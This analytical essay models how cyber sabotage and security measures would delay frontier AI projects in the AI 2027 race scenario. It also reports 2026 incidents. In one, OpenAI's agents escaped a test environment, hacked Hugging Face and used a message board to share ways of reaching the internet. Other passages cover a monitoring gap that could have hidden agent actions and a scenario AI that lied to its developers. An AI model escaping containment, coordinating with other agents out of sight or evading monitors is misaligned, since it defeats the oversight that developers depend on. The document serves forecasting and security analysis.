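Because DeepCent has less computing power, it progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, so its two-month lag in August will have grown by the time OpenBrain reaches superintelligence. If both kept those speeds, DeepCent would reach OpenBrain's December level eight months after OpenBrain did, so an attack would have to delay OpenBrain by more than eight months for DeepCent to get there first.

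The scenario's other numbers imply a smaller lead. In the "race" ending, DeepCent is three months behind in November. Dean gives DeepCent a multiplier of 200 in December, while OpenBrain's rises from about 70 in October to 1,000 in December, so by this measure DeepCent is less than two months behind. A forecaster who accepted everything else in the scenario could therefore estimate that OpenBrain would have to be delayed by anywhere from under two months to over eight for DeepCent to overtake it.

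### How long does conversion take?

W is the least certain quantity in these formulas. If W is close to zero, denying the leader its advantage is as hard as overtaking it. If W is a year or more, a leader that is two to nine months ahead can't gain a decisive advantage before its rival catches up, so sabotage isn't needed to prevent one. A short delay changes the outcome only when W is slightly shorter than the lead.

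The case for a long W rests on nuclear weapons. A leader that wants to dominate a nuclear power has to neutralise its arsenal before the rival realises what is happening and intervenes. IAPS doubts that even an early superintelligence could do this. A country can keep its nuclear command systems off outside networks, which makes them hard to reach with cyber attacks. The leader might try more speculative methods, such as swarms of tiny drones that block missile launches, but these are unlikely to disable every weapon. Dozens of warheads could remain, and the rival would probably launch them in retaliation.

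Building factories also takes time. In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in December 2027. In 2028 its AI promises the American military that within a few months it can provide weapons able to resist whatever China produces, and China's AIs promise their government the same. By the end of that year, new industrial zones produce a million robots a month, and in 2029 both countries are heavily armed. By then the United States has had superintelligence for more than a year and still hasn't subdued China. In this scenario, a lead of about three months was too short to do that, even without sabotage shortening it.

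Similarly, in the scenario's "slowdown" ending, AIs design new robots at superhuman speed, but someone still has to buy equipment, assemble machines and transport them. Converting a tenth of American car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. The buildup starts in February 2028, two months before superintelligence. A leader that prepares like this can shorten W, because some of the construction is finished before superintelligence arrives.

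Hendrycks and Khoja expect a lead to turn into power much faster. They argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could quickly develop new weapons and might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. They consider the ability to develop and field the next breakthrough sooner than anyone else more important than any one weapon. Some routes to power also wouldn't need many factories. In the "race" ending, China's leader believes that sufficiently advanced AI could let the United States easily bring about regime change in his country.

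The leader could also gain time to convert by sabotaging the follower. In the "slowdown" ending, American cyber attacks are slowing China's progress by 40% in February 2028. At that rate, work that would otherwise take China three months takes five. A leader that is three months ahead but needs four months to convert would therefore succeed only with the sabotage.

Neither side can estimate W reliably. The argument from nuclear deterrence seems stronger for leads of a few months, because it requires only that some of the rival's weapons survive, while a quick victory requires nearly all of them to fail. But an attacker can't be sure of that, and a government that fears a short W may think even a few weeks are worth fighting for.

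### Spending the lead on safety

A delay too short to change who wins can still leave the leader less time for safety work. In the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's oversight committee votes 6–4 in October 2027 to slow down after the company's safety team warns about its newest AI. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, finds that the AI has been lying, shuts it down, and trains a replacement, Safer-1, whose reasoning humans can read. Safer-1 speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for the model it replaces.

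This uses up OpenBrain's two-month lead, and by December the two projects are level. OpenBrain pulls ahead again only because the American government carries out its plan to move rival companies' computing power to it. By February, OpenBrain's multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150. OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in April 2028, four months later than in the "race" ending.

Even a short delay could be long enough to reduce safety work here. OpenBrain had no spare time, so any delay in October would have forced it to give up either safety work or its place in the race. A one-month delay would have left it a month behind in December. Even without sabotage, some researchers begged in April for more time to check whether the new superintelligence was safe, and OpenBrain went ahead because DeepCent was so close.

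A longer lead doesn't guarantee more safety work. In the "race" ending, DeepCent falls from two months behind to three, and China offers major concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leadership asks the president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and the race continues. Sabotage would not have reduced the time OpenBrain spent on safety, because OpenBrain had already decided not to use its lead for safety work.

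## How does an attack on an AI project turn into lost time?

How much time an attack takes from an AI project depends on how the project responds as well as on the damage. If an attack stops a training run for an afternoon, the project might be running again by evening, or it might stay stopped for two weeks while engineers work out how the attackers got in.

A project can lose time in four stages. It takes a while to notice the damage. It then goes back to its last sound checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from before the damage, and loses the work it has done since. It has to repair or replace whatever broke. Finally, it may secure itself against another attack before it resumes work. If every stage stops the whole project and no two stages overlap, the delay is

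D = time from the last sound checkpoint to the attack + time until the project notices + repair time + securing time.

The project loses all the time between when an attack starts and when it notices the attack, because until then it either stands idle or does work that it later has to throw away.

Usually some of the work carries on. The formula for a slowdown, D = s × T, then applies to each period in turn, and the delay is

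D = s₁T₁ + s₂T₂ + …

A project that stops completely for two weeks and then works at half speed for another two has a D of three weeks. Stages can also overlap. If one team repairs the damage in a week while another secures the network in two, the project loses two weeks rather than three.

### A visible outage

Suppose an attack stops a training run that saves a checkpoint every hour. The run loses half an hour of work on average, and never more than an hour. An alarm goes off within ten minutes, and engineers need two days to rebuild the system that failed. The managers then keep everything stopped for another two weeks to look for other ways an attacker could get in.

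The delay is about 16 days, and only 40 minutes of it comes from lost work and slow detection. Saving a checkpoint every ten minutes would reduce the delay by 25 minutes. Resuming work immediately after the repair would reduce it by two weeks, but the same attack might work again.

### Training runs fail all the time

Projects save checkpoints often because large training runs fail frequently even without sabotage. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training run for its largest model, on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, stopped 466 times over a 54-day period. Meta had planned 47 of those stops for maintenance. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and faulty hardware caused most of them. The run still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, and only three interruptions needed much manual work. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*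 (2025) reports 97% useful time for a three-month run on 9,600 chips.

Meta lost at most 5.4 of the 54 days, or less than 17 minutes per interruption on average. At that rate, an attacker would have to crash the run at least 600 times to delay it by a week.

Saving a checkpoint can take time too, so a project has to choose how often to do it. If a save takes c minutes and the run fails every F minutes on average, saving every x minutes costs a share of the run's time equal to

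c/x + x/(2F).

Here c/x is the time spent on saving, and x/(2F) is the work lost to failures, because a failure destroys half an interval's work on average. The total is smallest, at √(2c/F), when x = √(2cF). If a save takes half a minute and the run fails every three hours, the project should save about every 13 minutes, and it will lose 7.5% of its time. An attacker who doubles the number of failures raises the loss only to 10.5%, because the project can respond by saving more often. Over nine months, the extra 3% adds up to about eight days. This estimate leaves out restart time, which would double along with the failures.

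Ordinary failures are easier to deal with than attacks, though. Replacing a faulty chip fixes the fault, but an attacker may still be in the network after a repair and may have chosen damage that is hard to detect.

### Corruption found after six weeks

Now suppose an attack corrupts the run without stopping it, and the project finds out six weeks later. It has hourly checkpoints, but every one from those six weeks is corrupted. It has to go back to a checkpoint from before the attack and repeat six weeks of training. Finding the last sound checkpoint and removing the cause might take another week.

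| Stage | Visible outage | Hidden corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Last sound checkpoint to the attack | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Attack until the project notices | 10 minutes | 6 weeks |
| Repair | 2 days | 1 week |
| Securing the project | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Delay (D) | About 16 days | About 9 weeks |

The repair times are assumptions. The two weeks for securing the project match a pause that OpenAI announced in August 2026. A nine-week delay would use up about a third of a six-month lead, but a leader with three months to spare would still gain a decisive advantage.

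The delay could easily be longer or shorter than nine weeks. If the project had kept only a month of checkpoints, it would have to restart the run from the beginning. If the corruption spoiled only half of the project's research, the six weeks would count as three weeks of lost time, and the total delay would fall from nine weeks to six. The project might also redo the work faster the second time, since it already knows which settings worked. With 50% more computing power, six weeks of training would take four, although the extra chips would have to come from other experiments.

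An attack that makes training less efficient delays a project much less than one that ruins the training run. A run that goes 10% slower for six weeks loses about four days, and its checkpoints are still usable.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider it fairly easy to catch an attack that simply makes a model less capable. Developers routinely record a model's error rate with each checkpoint, so sudden damage stands out. They worry more about attacks that plant hidden behaviour, which may not show up in tests. They imagine a company that takes nine months to discover that someone has compromised its coding model. Nearly every program written in that time is suspect, and governments and companies rewrite years of infrastructure because they can't tell the good code from the bad.

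The same doubt could lengthen the delay from an attack on a research project. Engineers who can't establish when the corruption began have to throw away sound work to be safe. If they know only that it started between six and ten weeks ago, they have to go back ten weeks, and the delay rises from nine weeks to 13. A saboteur who wants the longest delay would therefore try to stay hidden, and Dean expects both sides to prioritize covert attacks at first for this reason.

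### How quickly do projects notice?

Some of the best recent evidence comes from an attack by AI agents, not by a state. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI was slow to notice the hacking. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* cites a Reuters report, based on people familiar with the investigation, that it went on for days and that OpenAI learned of it only after someone had notified the FBI. OpenAI then expanded its monitoring and replayed the recorded activity to test what the new system would have caught. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in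 the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

A real incident tested the monitoring system in September, when a model in training used a configuration error to reach the live internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

Hidden corruption would cause much less delay if a project detected it in minutes instead of weeks. If the project in the worked example had noticed after a day, its delay would have been about three weeks instead of nine. But the September result probably overstates how fast a project would notice a state's attack. OpenAI already knew what the July attack looked like when it replayed it. Its monitors also inspect the reasoning and internal activity of its own models, and a foreign intelligence service wouldn't run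 its hacking tools on those models.

### A quick repair can miss the cause

A smaller incident earlier in July shows the risk of going straight from repair back to work. By July 4, the agents' activity had caused an outage in an internal service that supplied software to OpenAI's systems. The agents had also been using a message board to tell each other how to get internet access. OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5, closed off a known weakness and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. It then resumed its cybersecurity evaluations.

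The agents hacked Hugging Face later that month. Joshua Saxe, a former technical lead for AI security at Meta, told ChinaTalk that after earlier escapes, OpenAI had thought the problem was fixed. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Suppose a project can close the security hole by stopping work for two weeks, and that otherwise it risks another attack that would delay it by nine weeks. Stopping shortens the expected delay if the chance of that attack is above two in nine, or about 22%. A project that has just suffered one successful attack might well put the chance higher.

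### The pauses of 2026

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI spent much longer on security than it had after the outage. It immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then checked each type of work before letting it resume.

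OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this form of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer and restarted it on August 28, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company didn't publish when that hold began. If it began in the last ten days of July, it lasted between four and six weeks. At the start of September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

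Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again after the September escape. This time it sent teams of AI agents to attack its own defences, and they found previously unknown software flaws. In some tests, agents got from one system to another and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed what they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed both reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on October 1, 11 days after the pause began.

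| What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models for release, summer 2026 | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28, perhaps 4 to 6 weeks |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, September 2026 | 11 days |

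The companies chose to make all of these pauses because of what their own AI agents had done, not because of sabotage by a state.

The delay to research was probably shorter than the pauses. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* stresses that the August pause did not cover all research or training. OpenAI hasn't published how much of its research stopped, but if half of it stopped for two weeks, and a fifth for another three weeks while the largest run was on hold, the formula gives a delay of 1.6 weeks. But the company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and some work on Astra, its next flagship model, was still on hold in mid-August pending a move to more secure systems.

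The August pause was also a response to early evidence that Astra might be able to attack well-protected systems without a person guiding it. OpenAI would have tightened its security for such a model anyway, so the two weeks are an uncertain guide to how long a company takes to recover from an attack.

A company that had found a foreign state in its network might need longer, because it couldn't switch off a foreign hacking team or read its records, as OpenAI could with the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. But a company with a rival two months behind would be under strong pressure to restart early, and I expect this would shorten the stop even if the company still had doubts about its network. Saxe describes that pressure in today's AI companies, where staff know how their models compare with those of other labs and feel they have little time for security.

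### Security slows research every day

Defences use up a project's resources even if nobody attacks it. There are few published figures for how much they use, but OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors. If that model use took up half of a project's computing power, monitoring would need another 10% of the total. Research might slow by less than 10%, because the project could give up its least useful experiments first.

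Isolation slows a project in ways that are harder to measure. Researchers wait for permission to run an experiment or install a program, and they hear less about what other teams have found. They may also lose access to their best AI models, which matters more as those models do more of the research.

Isolation can also affect training. Saxe points out that a model learns real-world tasks best with the kind of access it would have in use, so developers have to trade realism against safety. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without a connection to the live internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes the company's substitute, an "offline world" of stored web pages for agents to browse. OpenAI says that training and most evaluation don't need the live internet, so this restriction may not set the company back much once the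 substitute exists.

New procedures also take time. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, the company required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage of development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". Many of these requirements are meant to control OpenAI's own models, but isolation and monitoring would also hinder a saboteur.

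Small slowdowns add up to as long a delay as a successful attack causes. In a race that would otherwise take nine months, security measures that slow research by 5% to 6% add about 16 days, the same as the visible outage. A 19% slowdown adds nine weeks, the same as the hidden corruption.

### How long would the strongest protection take?

Security level 5 (SL5), which is meant to withstand the most capable states, would require far more than the measures OpenAI took in 2026. Dean reports that security specialists at a workshop in Berkeley in November 2024 considered whether an entire frontier project could reach SL5 in less than six months if the American government made AI security its top defence priority, with a dedicated budget of more than $100 billion. Of the 27 who answered, 15 disagreed that it could, six agreed and six were neutral.

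In the same poll, 17 of the 27 agreed that no company would achieve SL5 for its model weights unless the government helped and the law required or strongly encouraged it. Five disagreed. At a smaller session in January 2025, ten participants gave a 41.5% chance that OpenAI's planned giant computing cluster Stargate, or one of similar size, would meet SL5 before 2028.

These are small groups of people who chose to attend workshops on AI security, and they answered before AI became as good at finding software flaws as it is now. They were also estimating how long SL5 would take to build, not how much research a project would lose by building it, and a project can keep training models while it improves its security.

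Dean expects the leading American company to cut the number of employees with access to its most important recent findings from about 2,000 in December 2026 to 300 by April 2027 and 100 by the end of that year. A 95% cut would cripple most research organisations, but the company avoids this in his forecast because AI is doing nearly all of the research by then. A company that restricted access this much before its AI could replace the researchers would lose much more time.

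### Could defence cost more than the attacks?

Strict security could delay a project as much as a successful attack, because the attack delays it once, while security slows it for as long as the threat lasts. Suppose a leader takes 12 months to reach SL5, as Dean estimates for a top-priority government effort, and the work slows its research by 15%. It loses 1.8 months, or nearly eight weeks. That is almost as long as the delay from the hidden corruption, and the attacker might only have had to make the threat believable. The loss is proportional to the 15% slowdown, which is an assumption.

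The time lost to security matters less to the race if both projects lose it. If security slows both by 10%, both finish later, and a six-month lead grows to 6.7 months because the follower takes longer to do the work that separates them. The lead shrinks only if the leader's defences slow the leader more than the follower's defences slow the follower.

AI could also make defence easier. OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. The September pause is some evidence for this, because AI agents tested the new defences and the company resumed training within 11 days. Saxe says defenders have used AI to fix tens of thousands of software flaws, while attackers still mostly trick people or exploit flaws that are already public. Dean expects AI defenders to keep finding and patching bugs as attacks improve, and he tentatively thinks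 defence will have the advantage by the end of 2028.

That may be too late for a race that ends in 2027 or early 2028. AI defenders also miss things. In October 2026, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research disclosed several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier that year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions out of the monitoring system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but that the two groups hadn't verified the fixes.

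AI will probably speed up some parts of defence much more than others. It can search code for flaws continuously, but a project also has to vet its staff, decide who may see what, and sometimes wait for new equipment. These steps may account for much of the year Dean allows for SL5.

Defences against sabotage can be worthwhile even if they slow the leader considerably, because they also protect it from theft. The theft in *AI 2027* leaves OpenBrain only two months ahead. A leader that gave up two months of a six-month lead to prevent it would still be four months ahead, even if its rival lost no time to security.

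## How much delay do experts expect from cyber sabotage?

The slowdown rates in Dean's forecast imply that China's leading project would lose about one and a half to two months of research to cyber attacks during 2027, and the leading American project would lose 10 to 12 days. The rates are based on a poll of about ten security professionals and a good deal of judgment.

### A poll of ten people

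In January 2025, FAR.Labs, a Berkeley workspace for AI safety researchers, held an online forecasting session on AI security. For one question, participants imagined a cyberwar in which the United States and China were each trying to sabotage the other's AI development. They estimated how much better at hacking the American AI would have to be for the United States to gain at least one extra month of lead within three months. Their combined estimate was 23.2 times better.

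The poll measured an AI's hacking ability by its hacking horizon. This is how long a top professional team of five would take to do hacking tasks that the AI completes half the time, at no greater cost than the team. In the question, China's AI had a horizon of one day, so the American AI would need a horizon of about 23 days.

Both sides attack in this question, so the extra month is what the United States gains after subtracting its own losses. Dean converts this gain into a 33% slowdown.

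Ten people is a tiny sample, and Dean gives a response rate of 90%, so there may have been only nine answers. If 23.2 is a plain average of nine answers, eight people could have said 10 and one could have said 129. Dean interprets the result loosely, as an advantage of roughly 10 to 50 times. At the low end, a leader would need less than half the advantage that 23.2 suggests.

The poll also asked only about attacks by the leader, so it doesn't directly support Dean's estimates for Chinese sabotage. Its results imply that a leader needs a very large advantage in hacking to gain a month. A follower with worse AI may still have a chance, because it may not need to gain a month and may have ways to attack that depend little on its AI.

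### The forecast's slowdown rates

Dean estimates how much each side's sabotage slows the other at several dates. Each estimate is the percentage by which sabotage reduces a project's AI R&D progress multiplier.

| Date | OpenBrain's hacking horizon | DeepCent's hacking horizon | American advantage | US slows China by | China slows US by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 5 hours | 2 hours | 2.5 times | 2% | 1% |
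| April 2027 | 24 hours | 10 hours | 2.4 times | 3% | 2% |
| August 2027 | 400 hours | 100 hours | 4 times | 10% | 3% |
| December 2027 | 200,000 hours | 4,000 hours | 50 times | 40% | 5% |

The American rates fit the poll well. If each doubling of the advantage between August and December adds the same amount to the slowdown, a 23-fold advantage would slow China by 31%, close to the poll's 33%. The December rates also give about the right gain, since over three months China would lose 1.2 months and the United States 0.15, increasing the lead by slightly more than a month.

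The Chinese rates, by contrast, rise from 1% to 5% while China's AI goes from 2.5 times behind to 50 times behind. Dean evidently expects better AI to make a country a more effective saboteur even when its rival's AI improves faster. That is plausible, because a project has parts that its best AI doesn't protect, but the size of the effect is a guess.

The hacking horizons are partly extrapolations. Dean started from Cybench, a set of 40 problems from professional hacking competitions that took the fastest human teams between two minutes and 25 hours. Real hacking tasks are less neatly defined, and organisers choose competition problems that someone can solve. Dean therefore assumed that an AI solving every Cybench problem would have a horizon of only five hours on ordinary hacking tasks. He expected OpenBrain to reach that point in December 2026.

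Cybench can't measure improvement beyond a horizon of five hours, so Dean assumed that hacking ability would grow along with the AI R&D progress multiplier. OpenBrain's multiplier is five times DeepCent's in December 2027, and he converts this into a 50-fold advantage in hacking. The 40% slowdown depends on a horizon of 200,000 hours, which nobody could test directly because it is about a century of ordinary working time for the team of five.

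AI's hacking skills may keep up with its other skills. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that cyberwarfare would be one of the first AI skills to matter between states, partly because AI was already improving especially quickly at coding. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), developers can easily generate useful training data for cyber tasks, for example by having AI systems practise against themselves. A leader with more computing power could run more of this practice.

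One of Dean's footnotes contradicts his table. In the footnote, OpenBrain's multiplier in August 2027 is 25 instead of 27.78 because of Chinese sabotage, which is a 10% slowdown. The table gives a 3% slowdown, which would mean a multiplier of about 25.8 without sabotage. Dean probably used the rate for American sabotage of China by mistake, which is 10% that month.

### Adding up 2027

The total delay for the year depends on how the rates change between Dean's dates. If they rise steadily, China loses an average of 2.5% of its research speed from December to April, 6.5% from April to August and 25% from August to December. Each period lasts four months, so the delay is

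D = (2.5% + 6.5% + 25%) × 4 months = 1.36 months.

Dean defines sabotage success as what a side prevents "from one period to the next", which could mean that each success rate applies to the four months before its date. On that reading, China loses (3% + 10% + 40%) × 4 months, or about 2.1 months.

| How the rates apply | China's delay in 2027 | US delay in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Rising steadily between dates | 1.4 months | 10 days |
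| Each rate covers the previous four months | 2.1 months | 12 days |

About three quarters of China's delay comes in the last four months of the year. If the superhuman coder arrived on schedule but the race ended in August, China would have lost only about two weeks. *AI 2027* is a fast scenario, and its sabotage becomes effective just before the race ends.

If the footnote is right and the table is wrong, Chinese attacks would delay the United States by 18 to 21 days instead of 10 to 12. That is still only about a third of a two-month lead. A delay of that length could stop the leader from gaining a decisive advantage only if the leader had less than three weeks to spare.

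American sabotage matters more, adding between one and 1.7 months to the lead over the year after American losses are subtracted. That would lengthen a two-month lead by half or more, and the added time might let the leader convert superintelligence into power if its original lead was too short. But a leader that also does research twice as fast as the follower may not need the extra time.

### What sabotage achieves in the story

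In *AI 2027*, sabotage achieves little at first. The American attacks of February 2027 have only a small effect, even though officials already consider OpenBrain's newest model a critical advantage in cyberwarfare. The model is only slightly worse than the best human hackers, and the company can run thousands of copies at once. The small effect matches Dean's table, in which a 2% to 3% slowdown delays China by less than a day a month.

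In October, OpenBrain's less worried researchers and executives argue that a pause would sacrifice the American lead unless the government could sabotage DeepCent, which they say would probably require physical strikes. Dean's rates suggest they are slightly too pessimistic about cyber attacks. An average 25% slowdown of DeepCent over four months would recover only one month of the two-month lead that OpenBrain loses by slowing down.

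In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, no American cyber campaign decides the outcome. In November, OpenBrain's AI could carry out untraceable cyber attacks on China. DeepCent is three months behind by then, up from two in October. If Dean's rates rise steadily, sabotage accounts for about 0.6 months of delay between August and November. DeepCent's lack of computing power could explain the rest.

In the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, the two projects are level in December and both have extreme security, which the scenario describes as a "cyberwarfare deadlock". Two months later, OpenBrain is ahead again and uses hundreds of thousands of AI agents to slow China by 40%.

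That 40% is hard to reconcile with Dean's forecast. In his table, the same slowdown requires a 50-fold advantage in hacking and a multiplier five times DeepCent's. In February 2028, OpenBrain's multiplier is only a third higher than DeepCent's, but OpenBrain has five times as much computing power, so it can run far more agents. The poll's 23-fold threshold compares the two AIs' hacking skill and leaves out how many copies each side can run. A country with a modest advantage in skill might compensate by running more copies.

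### Why Dean expects defence to win

Dean tentatively expects defence to have the advantage by the end of 2028, assuming AI defenders improve along with the attackers. Defenders also have some lasting advantages. They can give their AI full access to their own code, while attackers usually have to work from outside with less information. They can disconnect systems, and the flaws they fix stay fixed. If defenders can find flaws faster than new software introduces them, attackers will find fewer and fewer ways in. Isolation and secrecy also explain why Dean expects China to survive American attacks in 2027.

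But the argument works best when the two sides' AIs are about equally good. A defender whose AI is 50 times worse will overlook flaws the attacker's AI can find, as Dean's forecast for December 2027 implies. Defence might still win later if the attacker's progress slows and the defender catches up.

*Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report on AI and the balance between cyber attack and defence, argues that AI's unreliability favours attackers. An attacker can often tolerate failed attempts, but a defender can't let an AI shut down important systems every time it raises a false alarm. If this remains true, defence may take longer to gain the advantage than Dean expects.

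### How good were AI hackers in 2026?

Measurements from 2026 put the leader far below a 23-fold advantage. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute gives its February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking task the best models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI also found, as described earlier, that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking. At that doubling time, a gap of g months gives an advantage of

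2^(g / 4.7).

Four months gives a 1.8-fold advantage and seven months a 2.8-fold one. A 23-fold advantage takes about four and a half doublings, or 21 months. For a six-month lead to give that advantage, the horizon would have to double about every 40 days.

Estimates of how quickly AI's offensive cyber capabilities double vary, but a lead of a few months isn't large enough under any of the estimates below. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that tested models with the help of ten security professionals. The study found that these capabilities have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, compared with every 9.8 months since 2019.

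| Estimate | Doubling time | Advantage from a 4-month gap | Advantage from a 7-month gap | Gap for a 23-fold advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 36 months |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 1.6 times | 2.3 times | 26 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 21 months |

These figures compare different measures. AISI's trend uses the length of task, measured by how long one expert would take, that a model completes 80% of the time, while the poll used a 50% success rate and a team of five. The different success rates may not change the doubling time much, because AISI's November estimate was eight months for both. But a ratio of task lengths on AISI's tests may not mean the same thing as the ratio the security professionals had in mind.

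The two newest models in that AISI analysis were also well above the trend. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same for five of them. Those tasks would take an expert eight to 12 hours, and AISI had no longer ones. It therefore couldn't tell where the models would start to fail, or whether they were the start of a faster trend. The leader's advantage over a follower that only matches earlier models could be larger than 2.8-fold, but the tests can't measure how much larger.

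These tests also don't show what AI hackers could do to a frontier project. AISI ran a later version of Mythos Preview on two longer simulated attacks, and it completed one of them in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3. The targets were small networks without active defenders, and the AI started with access to them. A frontier project under threat from a foreign state would be a much harder target, and AISI warns that its results don't show how well these skills carry over to defended systems.

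Hacking ability in early 2026 was not far from Dean's forecast. He expected a horizon of 50 minutes in December 2025, which he would convert into about four hours of work for one person. Lyptus Research found that the best models released in early 2026 succeeded half the time on tasks of roughly three hours. The gap between the US and China also fits his forecast so far. A four-to-seven-month lag implies an advantage of 1.8 to 2.8 times, and Dean forecasts 2.5 times for December 2026. He expects American sabotage to slow China by only 2% at that point, a loss of one day every seven weeks.

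The 2026 figures are less reassuring for a follower if the doubling time shortens. In Dean's forecast, OpenBrain's hacking horizon grows 500-fold between August and December 2027, doubling every two weeks. At that rate, a two-month lead gives a 22-fold advantage, almost exactly what was needed according to the poll. At AISI's 2026 pace, the same lead gives only a 1.3-fold advantage. Someone who doubts that AI will speed up its own research this much should also doubt that a leader a few months ahead could slow its rival by 40%.

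### Is the follower really the weaker attacker?

The follower has more reason to attack, because every month the leader loses brings the two projects closer together. But at Dean's rates, the follower causes only a fifth to a quarter as much delay as it suffers. If that is right, a cyberwar makes the leader's position safer. This conclusion depends on AI doing most of the hacking, and a follower has several ways around that.

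#### Insiders

In 2026 the follower probably has more people inside the leader's project than the leader has inside the follower's. Dean estimates that in December about 20 of the 2,000 OpenBrain employees with access to its most important recent findings are leaking them to China, while only three of DeepCent's 400 are leaking theirs to the United States. Participants in the poll also thought an American project was more likely to be infiltrated. They gave a 51% chance that an American government project with 200 top researchers would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if the project had selected its researchers to avoid this, and a 32% chance for a Chinese project.

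An insider who can pass on secrets can't necessarily delay the project, and an attack could expose a source China would rather keep. Dean also expects China to lose its last insider at OpenBrain by the end of 2027. China's best chance to use insiders therefore comes early, when AI hackers are not yet good enough to cause much delay alone.

#### Human hackers

Dean estimates how many top hackers each side's AI could replace on tasks that take 200 working hours. His own figures suggest that the skilled hackers states already have will matter more than AI until the second half of 2027.

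| Date | OpenBrain's AI | DeepCent's AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2027 | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 |
| August 2027 | 10 | 3 |
| December 2027 | 6,000 | 200 |

RAND describes a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states as involving about 1,000 people, up to $1 billion and several years of work. In August 2027, ten extra hackers would make little difference to such an operation. By December, the American AI provides 30 times as many hackers as the Chinese AI. If each country also has 1,000 people of similar skill, the American total is 7,000 and the Chinese total 1,200, so the advantage shrinks from 30-fold to about sixfold. This calculation is crude, because hackers working together aren't simply interchangeable, but it shows how human hackers could reduce the American advantage.

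Cheaper AI hackers would gradually remove this protection. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) predicts that AI agents that run their own cyber operations will reduce the labour cost of attacks and make some damaging ones easier to carry out. A large force of trained people is less of an advantage once a rival can run equally capable agents on its chips. The paper also notes that states have used cyberspace more for espionage than for sabotage, and predicts that they will still want to avoid undue escalation. A follower with good hackers might therefore refrain from sabotage.

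The leader's defences matter as much as the attackers' abilities. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported in January that many AI labs still had security closer to a university's or a start-up's. A follower doesn't need the world's best AI to attack a company like that. OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their security later in the year, but other companies may still be less prepared. Dean expects American security to lag at first because the data centres are so spread out.

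#### Stolen models

A follower could also steal the leader's AI and use it for hacking, which would give the follower an attacker as good as the stolen model without months of training. In *AI 2027*, China briefly has close to the best AI hacker after such a theft.

In Dean's table, however, the theft barely reduces OpenBrain's lead in hacking ability. OpenBrain's hacking horizon is 2.5 times DeepCent's in December 2026 and still 2.4 times in April 2027, two months after the theft, because OpenBrain has built a better model by then. A stolen model would therefore help most in the first few weeks. A theft late in the race would be more useful for sabotage, because by that stage two months of progress make a much bigger difference to hacking ability.

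#### Attacks that work only once

The follower's sabotage may not slow its target at a steady rate, because some flaws can be exploited only once before the target finds and fixes them. If China had only one such flaw to exploit, its sabotage would cause almost no delay for most of the year and then perhaps a long delay.

The expected delay of 10 to 12 days could describe a gamble of this sort. In the worked example given earlier, an attack that corrupts a training run unnoticed delays a project by nine weeks. A chance of between one in six and one in five of such a delay gives an expected delay of 10 to 12 days. The leader would usually lose no time, but a government that looked only at the average would miss the risk of losing more than a two-month lead.

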